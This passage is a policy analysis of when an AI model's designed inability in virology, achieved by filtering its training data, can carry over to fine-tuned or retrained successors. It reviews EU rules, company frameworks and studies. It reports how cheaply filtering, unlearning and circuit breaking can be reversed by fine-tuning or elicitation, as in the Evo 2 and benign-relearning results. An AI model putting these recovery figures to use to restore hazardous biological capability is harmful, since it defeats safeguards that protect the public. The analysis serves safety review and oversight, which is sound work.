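| Outside testing before release | Has qualified independent evaluators test the model | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
| Outside testing after release | Gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe |
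| Regular updates | Sends the AI Office a new Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among its most capable | If the model is similarly safe on every identified risk |
| Publication | Publishes a summary of the Model Report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | If the model is similarly safe |

None of these exemptions covers the developer's own evaluations, though the developer may be able to skip some of them under the general permission not to repeat work that is still appropriate. The "similarly safe" status mainly removes the requirement for independent evaluators. Removing it is questionable for an inability credit, because independent evaluators can check the elicitation without a commercial interest in the result.

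A developer that uses the lighter route must still explain to the AI Office, in its Model Report, how the reference model and the successor meet the criteria. The AI Office does not have to approve the explanation before release, so the explanation is closer to a nuclear operator's written evaluation than to a license amendment. The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market, but it may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

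### When a reference model loses its status

A reference model loses its status if the developer comes to have good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This could happen if researchers discovered an inexpensive way to restore the virology knowledge missing from the predecessor. The developer then has six months either to find another safe reference model that the successor is similar to, or to bring the successor under all the ordinary duties, including completing every part of the assessment that it previously skipped or reduced.

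Six months is a long time to keep a model on the market when the evidence for its safety has failed. The successor probably has the same weakness if it shares the predecessor's filter and training method. Other parts of the chapter may require the developer to act sooner. If the developer can no longer show that the successor's risks are acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The six months are best understood as time to redo the assessment, not as a reason to keep relying on the inability meanwhile.

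### Whether a successor can become a reference

A developer may release several models in a row. If the developer qualified for lighter duties on the second model by comparing it with the first, can it qualify for them on the third by comparing that model with the second?

Samwald and colleagues do not say directly whether a model that took the lighter route can itself serve as a reference, but the better reading of their chapter is that it cannot. A model released since the chapter's publication must have completed the full assessment to serve as a reference. If a reference loses its status, they tell the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the successor's full assessment, which implies that a model on the lighter route has not completed it.

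A developer could argue the opposite. The rule on outside testing contains its own exception for similarly safe models, so a developer that used the exception has arguably done everything the full assessment required. The developer has also sent the AI Office a Model Report. This argument is strongest when the developer skipped only outside testing.

The answer matters because small increases add up, as they do under the NRC's moving baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer treats a rise of one percentage point on a virology benchmark as negligible. Comparing each new model with the one before would allow the tenth successor to score ten points higher than the model that went through the full assessment, while comparing every successor with that original model would limit the rise to one point. An inability credit should use the second method whatever the Code permits, because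 the original model is the only one on which anyone demonstrated the inability in full.

### Changes to a model already on the market

Many changes produce a new version of an existing model rather than a new model. The chapter treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes, or given different tools or safeguards, as the same model. It does not specify how much change would make a version a new model. In comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version, so the developer has to identify which version is the reference.

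Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for considering the risks acceptable. These grounds can include more training after the initial phase, new tools, or more computing power for each answer, if they materially change what the model can do. They also include a serious incident involving a similar model and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results, so an inability credit can expire even if the model has not changed.

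If a developer's deliberate change triggers an update to the report, the developer must finish the updated report and a new full assessment before offering the changed version to users. For other triggers, such as an incident, it has a "reasonable amount of time". So if continued training has materially undermined the old safety argument, the developer must test the new version before releasing it.

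The developer decides whether a change reaches that threshold, partly guided by its original Model Report, which must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, that is a ground for an update. A developer relying on a filter could list changing the filter's settings, training on new biology text and adding a search tool. A vague list would leave a later reviewer with little to enforce.

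Developers also run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance, such as after a set amount of additional training or a change in who has access. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the standards for full evaluations. They can show that a fuller assessment is needed, but a low score is weak evidence that an inability has survived.

### Google DeepMind's trigger for new tests

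Companies had begun writing their own rules before the Code appeared. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these companies' policies, nine of which address how often to evaluate a model. The policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic handle changed models quite differently.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to a two-stage procedure. The company defines capability levels at which a model without safeguards could contribute to significant or severe harm. Before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, it tests the model against those levels in a "critical capability assessment". Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt.

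A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The second condition closely resembles the wording of Measure 7.6.

The company checks versions of the model for improvement after each round of post-training. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may then run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm the model remains below the levels of concern.

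Google DeepMind measures a model's improvement against the last version that went through a critical capability assessment. This catches small improvements that add up to a material one, which comparing each version only with its predecessor could miss. The company also sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious danger levels, so a model should trigger a warning before it reaches one of those levels between assessments.

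Relying on general benchmarks is a weakness when a model has a designed inability, because a developer could add a few million words of virology to the model's training data without changing its average score in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A check of the model's origin could reveal the change only if reviewers examined the training data and the filter as well as the parent model. The lighter dangerous-capability tests might also catch it, but the company says only that it "may" run them.

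The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's 2026 version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This objection applies to later versions of a model because Google DeepMind decides both whether performance has improved materially and whether the improvement matters.

### OpenAI's presumption for derived models

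OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires testing for any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards do not address. The requirement covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers smaller updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

A footnote states the presumption explicitly. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross its lower danger threshold, called "High", then models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from that model (quantizing means storing the parameters less precisely to save memory) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This does not apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give people with basic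 technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

This is the most direct statement in the three companies' policies that a safety finding can pass from one model to another. The approach is attractive because most fine-tuned models closely resemble their parents and a company may release many of them. But it relies on someone noticing the unexpected increase. If nobody tests a fine-tuned model because everyone assumes it resembles its parent, evidence against that assumption may never appear.

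The presumption is also riskier for a parent model with a designed inability than for one that is weak in general, though the footnote treats them alike. A small model that scores badly on everything, including virology, is unlikely to become dangerous after a modest fine-tune, whereas a powerful model with a gap in its knowledge has the general ability to use whatever virology the fine-tuning supplies.

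OpenAI requires a reassessment when the conditions of release change so much that its existing reports no longer reasonably apply, even if the model has not changed. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune the model and publishing the parameters. Both matter for an inability credit because they give outsiders a way to restore the missing capability. A finding made when the model was available only through the company's own interface may then be inadequate.

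The presumption does not extend to derivatives of a model that has crossed the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had met the still higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the presumption would not cover a smaller model distilled from Astra on cyberattacks. The footnote leaves open whether the presumption could still cover that smaller model on biology if Astra were below the High threshold there. A reviewer would need to know, because an inability credit concerns one capability at a time.

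These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal obligations, restates the European rules in slightly looser terms. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly report on a leading model if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools "have not changed". OpenAI writes instead that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code also allows a developer to skip the report if the model is similarly safe on every identified risk. OpenAI cites this provision without saying that it must hold for every risk. These differences may only be abbreviations, but a reviewer should apply the Code's wording.

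The Code also commits developers to running lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, while OpenAI says that it "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model.

### Anthropic's periodic reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes its main risk analysis, the Risk Report, every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It does not publish a Risk Report with each new release, but it separately issues system cards, which describe individual models. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

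Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend) and the automation of research.

This trigger works reasonably well for a company whose newest model is usually its most dangerous, but it would not protect an inability credit. Suppose a company sells both a powerful general model and a version without virology knowledge, and a later update to the second restores that knowledge. The updated model is no more capable than the general model, which the company has already analysed, so the change triggers no extra analysis. Yet customers who chose the restricted version because it lacked virology knowledge could no longer rely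 on that inability. The next Risk Report would cover the updated model, but that report could be months away.

Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. That could be sensible for a family of light fine-tunes from one filtered model. The justification should then show that the models share the cause of the inability, not just similar scores.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* divided testing into a preliminary assessment and a comprehensive one. This was closer to the choice between a short test and a full retest, although neither version of the policy is specifically meant to pass on an inability credit.

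Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments against severe hidden misalignment in the company's current models. One draws on experience with earlier models, and another on an assessment of the current models themselves. These arguments concern what a model is inclined to do, not what it is able to do, but the same structure would suit an inability credit. The predecessor's record would support the conclusion about the successor alongside other evidence.

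### American law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

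California regulates disclosure and lets each company set its own threshold for a substantial modification. A developer that measured modification only by computing power or general benchmark scores could overlook a small fine-tune that restores a missing capability. A developer that credits a model with an inability would do better to count any change to the cause of that inability as substantial, however little training it involves.

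### Changes approved in advance

Under American medical-device law, regulators can settle such questions before the change happens. Makers of AI software for medical devices want to retrain it as new patient data arrive, but a new application for every significant update would be slow. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application if it follows the plan.

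Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should describe the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. It should set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including the results that an update must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the manufacturer's procedures will control the risks. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

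A plan for a model trained on filtered data could work similarly. The developer might ask the reviewer to agree in advance to fine-tunes that use up to a stated number of tokens, include only data that has passed through the original filter, and add no new tools. The plan would name the short test that each version must pass and the score at which the credit lapses. Buhl and colleagues' safety case with a buffer for additional training uses similar reasoning, but a change plan would also specify the kind of data and the tests.

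Such a plan settles what counts as a small change before the developer has a finished product waiting for release. It works only for changes that the developer can foresee and describe precisely. It suits routine fine-tuning for customers, but not a successor retrained from scratch at ten times the size, because nobody can specify beforehand which test results would make up for so large a change.

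Section 515C also addresses chained references, which the EU Code leaves unsettled. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer may compare the new device only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes.

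## The record a credit must rest on

A company or regulator judging a changed model has to compare it with an earlier version, and can do so only if someone recorded enough about that version. For an inability credit, the baseline record serves this purpose, much as the safety analysis report does for a nuclear plant. It should cover the exact claim, the training data and filter, the model's ancestry, the elicitation, the data and computing needed to restore the missing capability, and the tools and access that users have. If the developer leaves one of these out, a reviewer will miss the corresponding kind of change.

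*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025) contains most of the evidence such a record needs. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. One model learned from all the data. For the others, the team first removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The models were otherwise alike, so the filtering is the likely cause of any large difference between them.

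The filter had up to two stages. The first checked documents against a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which the team had used a language model to extract from scientific papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this stage. Those containing two or more of the terms could then go to a classifier to determine whether they were really hazardous. Running both stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

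The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that was richer in scientific text. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

### The claim and its threshold

The record should name the missing capability, the test used as a proxy for it, and the score above which the credit lapses. It should also explain why that score is informative about real harm. A claim such as "the model is safe in biology" doesn't help judge a successor, because nobody could say what would disprove it.

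O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote it to cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. It measures a model's knowledge, not its ability to help someone carry out an attack. The team adopted the benchmark as its target and did not try to define the limit of acceptable knowledge. A developer who wants a credit has to define that limit and argue that a model with a low score lacks facts an attacker would need.

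How testers score the questions also matters. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions after seeing only the options. The team therefore reported results on two stricter versions. One drops those 405 questions, and the other hides the options and checks which of the four answers is most probable under the model.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions removed | Options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
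|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored about that with the options hidden, but nine or ten points higher with only the shortcut questions removed. A developer who recorded only "fails WMDP-Bio" could later switch to whichever version of the test made the successor look better. A reviewer can detect the switch if the record gives the exact version and threshold. The threshold also needs some margin, since the team's own figures for the unfiltered model on the same questions range from 43.0% to 43.6%.

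The record should also include the last column, because the nearly unchanged general scores help show that the filter caused the gap. The team also ruled out unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions as the cause. Training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two points, and the gap remained.

### The training data and the filter

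On the team's test collection, the blocklist caught about 98% of hazardous documents, which implies a filter miss rate of about 2%. The collection consisted of scientific papers, rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that a language model had labelled. The team took those web pages from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not have missed any of them. The 2% therefore applies to scientific papers and their rewrites. The miss rate on ordinary web pages, which made up most of the training data, is unknown.

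The blocklist terms also came from the same collection of papers used to write the benchmark's questions. A hazardous subject absent from that collection could get past the filter without affecting the test score. A developer should record where the filter's examples came from and estimate the miss rate from a random sample that includes documents the filter let through. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly notes that training sets described as 0% unsafe are so only according to the labelling system that sorted the images.

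Small filtering errors can matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their filter's labels and found that even a slight rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made less difference when it was already high. Shilov and colleagues tried to stop a small model from learning Spanish when it was trained on English and Spanish stories. With filtering alone, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a little Spanish text slipped through. A rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% may therefore do more damage than a rise from 20% to 22%.

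The miss rate is also a proportion. If a successor trains on ten times as much similar text with the same filter, about ten times as much hazardous text will get through, so the record should estimate that amount as well as the rate.

If the filter's settings are on file, a reviewer can detect that someone has loosened it. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more lenient classifier threshold, and this one change cut the share of documents removed in the final phase from 5.0% to 2.0%. A list of data sources lets the reviewer spot additions, such as a journal archive or text in another language. The web text in *Deep Ignorance* was in English, and the paper's blocklist would presumably miss much hazardous text in Russian or Chinese.

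### The model's ancestry

O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models of the same size and design, so a developer can't tell them apart by parameter count. Some were trained on filtered data throughout, some with different filters in different phases, and some with no filter. A developer who picked the wrong one as the starting point for a successor could lose the inability without changing anything else.

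The ancestry entry should list the parent model, every training stage with its data, and any other model that generated text used in training. A reviewer can then detect a successor that was built from an unfiltered branch or trained on an unfiltered model's outputs.

The record should include training meant to improve safety. The team tried to make some filtered models safer by training them on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests, perhaps because the false documents still taught them to recognise the vocabulary and guess better.

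### Elicitation methods and effort

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models worked examples, searched automatically for prompts that would draw out correct answers, and disturbed the models' internal activity. They ran the same tests on *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the options were hidden. Circuit breaking resisted worked examples better, while filtering did better on average against the automatically chosen prompts. Combining the two generally worked best. Disturbing the filtered models' internal activity was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores but did not work when the options were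 hidden. The team suspects the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

The team acknowledges that stronger attacks might elicit more capability from the models. Their models were not trained as chatbots or agents, so the results do not cover a successor that plans its own work over many steps. Recording the elicitation method lets a reviewer see whether the developer tested the successor less hard than its predecessor. It also lets the developer use the same method on both versions, as the NRC required for changes to a plant.

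*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) offers a checklist for reporting such tests, developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They should also say which results would rule the capability in or out, and what evidence would overturn their conclusion. The entry on active safeguards is particularly important here because a model can refuse to share knowledge it has. Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body that then vouches for it.

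The checklist is a good basis for this part of the record, but it deals with tests and has no item on training data. A developer could therefore complete it without documenting the cause of the inability.

### The measured relearning cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models protected only by safeguards added after training.

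They then repeated the procedure with harmless encyclopedia text, which is closer to how most developers train a successor. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A record should include both results, because a developer making an ordinary update needs to know whether harmless training weakens the inability.

The tested amount is small by a developer's standards, about 0.06% of the text the models were originally trained on. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative buffer of 10% of pretraining compute would allow about 55 billion tokens for a model like this, about 180 times what the team tested. These experiments could not justify a buffer that large, even if most of the new text were harmless.

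*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also puts the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100, provided that suitable data is already available. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not a great obstacle but think that data may be. The benchmark's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The record should list data and computing separately, because a newly published dataset could remove most of the obstacle without changing the computing cost.

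The two papers also describe the endpoint differently. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps, whereas the protein study gives 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to recover the lost performance. The developer should record the score at several points and state whether the capability came back or the testers stopped before it did, so that a reviewer can tell the two apart.

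A developer also cannot borrow another model's figure for how much training would restore the capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining raised the amount of training needed to relearn it more than 20-fold over filtering alone in a model with a billion parameters. If the record includes a measured amount, a reviewer can tell when a successor's new training data approaches it, or when a new technique has reduced it.

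### Tools and supplied information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use hazardous information that someone supplies. They had an AI model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The closed-book version gave the filtered models only the question, and the open-book version also included the abstract.

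The filtered and unfiltered models all did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when given the answer. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team fine-tuned a model on hazardous text and then gave it the abstract as well.

Suppose a developer earns a credit for a filtered model with no internet access and later connects it to a search engine. The model's weights, or parameters, have not changed, so repeating the original closed-book tests without the search engine will give the same scores. But the credit covered a model that had to work from memory. Users now have one that can find and read the missing text, so the open-book result is the relevant one.

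O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could look up the same information, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for their questions, which a layperson could answer from the abstract, but less reassuring for a powerful model that can find, compare and combine hundreds of papers, a case their small models could not test. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples provided by a search tool. Adding a new search tool should therefore suspend the credit until the developer has tested the model with the tool attached. Those tests may show that the danger is still low.

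*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that a model lacks certain knowledge from claims that it can use only approved tools. A credit for a filtered model usually depends on both. If they are written separately, a reader can easily see that adding a search engine makes only the claim about tools false.

The record should also say who can retrain the model, because the relearning cost becomes the main protection once the company publishes the weights.

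### Which evidence survives retraining

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem in products such as self-driving cars. Manufacturers want to retrain a component when new data arrives, but even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects, so current practice is to redo the whole safety case. Under *transfer assurance*, the developer keeps the parts of the case that the change has not affected and reassesses the rest.

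When writing the original safety case, the developer sets up a monitor for each assumption that might stop being true. If the case for a speech recogniser assumes adult voices, for example, a monitor checks whether children are using it. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess the effect and write a change impact report. The developer then decides how to retrain the model and how much of the case to redo. It is preferable to make these decisions together, because a narrower change to the model leaves more of the old evidence intact.

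Picardi and colleagues divide development into six stages. The approach might work as follows for a filtered model that the developer retrains on newer data with the same filter.

| Stage | Evidence behind the credit | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Intended users and uses | Stands if these are the same |
| Requirements | The claim and threshold | Stands |
| Data | Sources, filter settings and miss rate | The settings stand, but the new data needs a fresh miss rate |
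| Training | Ancestry and training log | Needs a new log |
| Verification | Test scores and relearning cost | Needs new results, possibly from a short test |
| Deployment | Tools and access | Stands if these are the same |

Transfer assurance is less developed for retrained models, where a credit needs it most. Picardi and colleagues drew on networks in which engineers freeze most of the layers and retrain the rest. Fine-tuning a language model may alter every parameter, leaving no frozen part to exempt. They also left a method for assuring partly retrained models to future work. Transfer assurance is therefore more useful for sorting the documentation than for predicting how a new set of parameters will behave.

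Lee and colleagues provide a template for the updated case, whose main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the previous one on safety benchmarks, and that ongoing safety measurements stay within limits declared in advance. Timestamps and automatic links tie each piece of evidence to a version.

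An inability credit needs a stricter comparison than the template's "no statistically significant degradation", which a developer can meet too easily with a small test. On 100 questions, a rise from 25% to 35% correct answers would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it could mean that the knowledge is coming back. It is safer to set the largest tolerable rise in advance and require the developer to show that the true rise is smaller. Lee and colleagues use this kind of test elsewhere, for systems that have no correct answers to measure against. The developer should also compare each successor with the model in the baseline record, not with the previous version.

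### A specimen record for V1

V1 is an invented chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and all the figures here are also invented. Its developer filtered virology out of the training data. The last column restates each entry as a condition that a later reviewer can check. If any of these conditions occurs, the reviewer must reexamine the credit but may still keep it.

| Entry | What the developer recorded for V1 | Review the credit if |
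|---|---|---|
| Claim | V1 lacks the specialist virology knowledge needed to give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The claim excludes chemistry, cyberattacks and V1's use of hazardous text that a user pastes in. | Anyone relies on the credit for another danger or a wider group of users |
| Threshold | At most 30% on 1,000 private virology questions with the options hidden, including the margin of error. Guessing scores 25%. V1 scored 26%, plus or minus 3 points. | The developer changes the questions, the scoring or the threshold |
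| Training data | 1 trillion tokens of English web text, books and computer code, with a list of sources | The developer adds a source or a language, or substantially more text |
| Filter | Blocklist and classifier in every training phase, with all settings on file. The filter removed 6% of documents. | Anyone changes a setting or skips a phase |
| Filter miss rate | 2% for scientific papers and 5% for web pages. Experts estimated both from random samples that included documents the filter had passed. | A new sample gives a higher rate, or the estimated amount of missed text grows |
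| Ancestry | Trained from random parameters, then fine-tuned on 200,000 filtered examples of conversation. No other model wrote any of the training text. | A successor has another parent, or learns from another model's outputs |
| Elicitation | Worked examples, automatically chosen prompts and fine-tuning, with refusals and outside safeguards switched off. Two specialists spent four weeks on the tests. | Testers use less effort on a successor, or a stronger method appears |
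| Relearning cost | After training on 200 million tokens of virology papers, V1 scored 28%. After 250 million it scored 33%, above the threshold. Computing for the longer run cost about $40, not counting the work of collecting the papers. | Training since V1 includes more than 20 million tokens of biology text in total, or relearning becomes cheaper |
| Tools and access | Text chat on the company's servers. V1 has no search tool and cannot run code. Customers cannot fine-tune it, and the weights are private. | The developer adds a tool, offers fine-tuning or releases the weights |
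| Comparison | The developer compares every successor with V1, however many versions come between them | The developer can no longer run V1 or reproduce its tests |

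## When the successor is fine-tuned or retrained

A reviewer can use the conditions in V1's record to decide when to reexamine a credit. The right conclusion then depends on why the capability is missing, because a successor made by further training starts from its predecessor's parameters. If the developer suppressed a capability the model had already learned, those parameters may still contain most of what the capability needs, whereas a capability the model never learned has to come from the new training.

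### Why suppressed knowledge comes back

Most unlearning methods train a finished model to stop giving certain answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the effect is fragile. It divides a model's possible answers into those that express the target knowledge and those that don't. Unlearning makes the first group less likely overall, but it may leave the ranking within that group unchanged, with the correct answer still first. Later training that happens to make the group more likely again brings the knowledge back, even if the training data contain none of it.

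The explanation covers only knowledge that a model picked up in fine-tuning, because its mathematics does not describe pretraining, where models learn most of their biology. But experiments show the same pattern for pretrained knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related public text and found an effect called *benign relearning*. A model fine-tuned on public medical articles gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons that it had supposedly unlearned, and a model fine-tuned on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter reproduced passages from the books word for word.

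A fair test compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes such an experiment on image models, in which Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned and retrained models using only data that both were allowed to keep. The forgotten ability came back under most unlearning methods, while the model retrained without the data stayed robust. Similarly, fine-tuning on the encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models unchanged. These two results are the best evidence for carrying a credit through an ordinary fine-tune when the inability comes from filtering.

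### Which harmless data restores unlearned knowledge

Checking that the new data avoid the dangerous subject gives a developer some reason to keep the credit for an unlearned model, but not a conclusive one. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, found that more knowledge came back when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned material, but that all the harmless data tested had some effect.

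In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated *BLUR*'s comparison and found two problems with it. The datasets differed in size, and *BLUR* measured recovery after one pass through each, so models trained for longer on the larger datasets. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. They gave every dataset the same number of training steps and used the highest score reached during training. The advantage of closely related text then largely disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

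They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. To test this, they took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained questions about the same ten authors, covering details such as their birthplaces but not their names. The second contained questions about other authors' full names, in the same wording as the unlearned questions. Fine-tuning on the second dataset consistently brought back more of the missing names. In one comparison, it took only a few steps, while the first dataset brought back none even after many.

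A reviewer who searched the second dataset for the ten authors would have found nothing. A search by topic therefore cannot show that an update preserves an unlearned model's inability, so the developer has to test the successor. The effect may be weaker in virology, which is very different from invented names. Unlearning may also improve, since Yoon and colleagues largely prevented the recovery by rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning them. But because of benign relearning, developers cannot currently claim that an unlearned inability has survived a small fine-tune unless they test for it.

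### The Evo 2 experiments

Filtering holds up better in some kinds of model than in others. Evo 2 is a model that reads and predicts DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data so that the model would not help anyone design a dangerous human virus. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, and two teams used the 7-billion-parameter version to test whether this would undo the filter.

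Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the model on the genomes of 110 harmful human viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the genomes of 181 viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that gave the four letters of DNA equal probability would score 4.

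| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 human viruses | Median perplexity on 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model learned a lot about the viruses in its new training data and much less about others. On the 12 viruses it had not seen, its advantage over the control was not statistically significant. The team also tested whether it could predict which mutations would help another unseen virus escape the immune system. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, the original did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored a little of the missing ability, and it might have restored more if the team had had the resources to train on long stretches of DNA, as Evo 2's developers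 did.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how far the recovery spreads. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on a group of related viruses, leaving one out, and then tested the model on the missing virus. When that virus was a close relative, the model needed only 50 training steps, or less than an hour on one high-end chip, to predict it as well as it predicted the harmless DNA in its original training data. With more distant relatives, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. A small update can therefore restore knowledge of the subject it covers and closely related ones while leaving the rest of the gap in place.

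The same team found that Evo 2 had some of the capability before fine-tuning. Its own predictions about the effects of mutations in human viruses had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, and fine-tuning for about 29 chip-hours raised this to 0.164. But the team could also predict the effects without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity. This worked about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A reviewer who looked only at Evo 2's outputs would therefore have credited it with an inability that it only partly had, and a successor could inherit at most that partial inability.

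Neither team had an unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare against, so they could not say how much of the lost ability they had restored. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* makes that comparison for a related kind of model, trained with and without viral proteins at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every size and cost under $80 in computing.

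The largest models needed roughly a billion tokens to recover, several times what O'Brien and colleagues' language models withstood. Recovery still took little compute and little effort to gather data, because the models are small and most of the data are public.

An average over a whole subject can also overstate how much computing is needed to restore the most dangerous part of it. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, performance on the viruses of greatest concern recovered with about a third of the computing needed for the slowest group.

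### When permitted data weakens a filter

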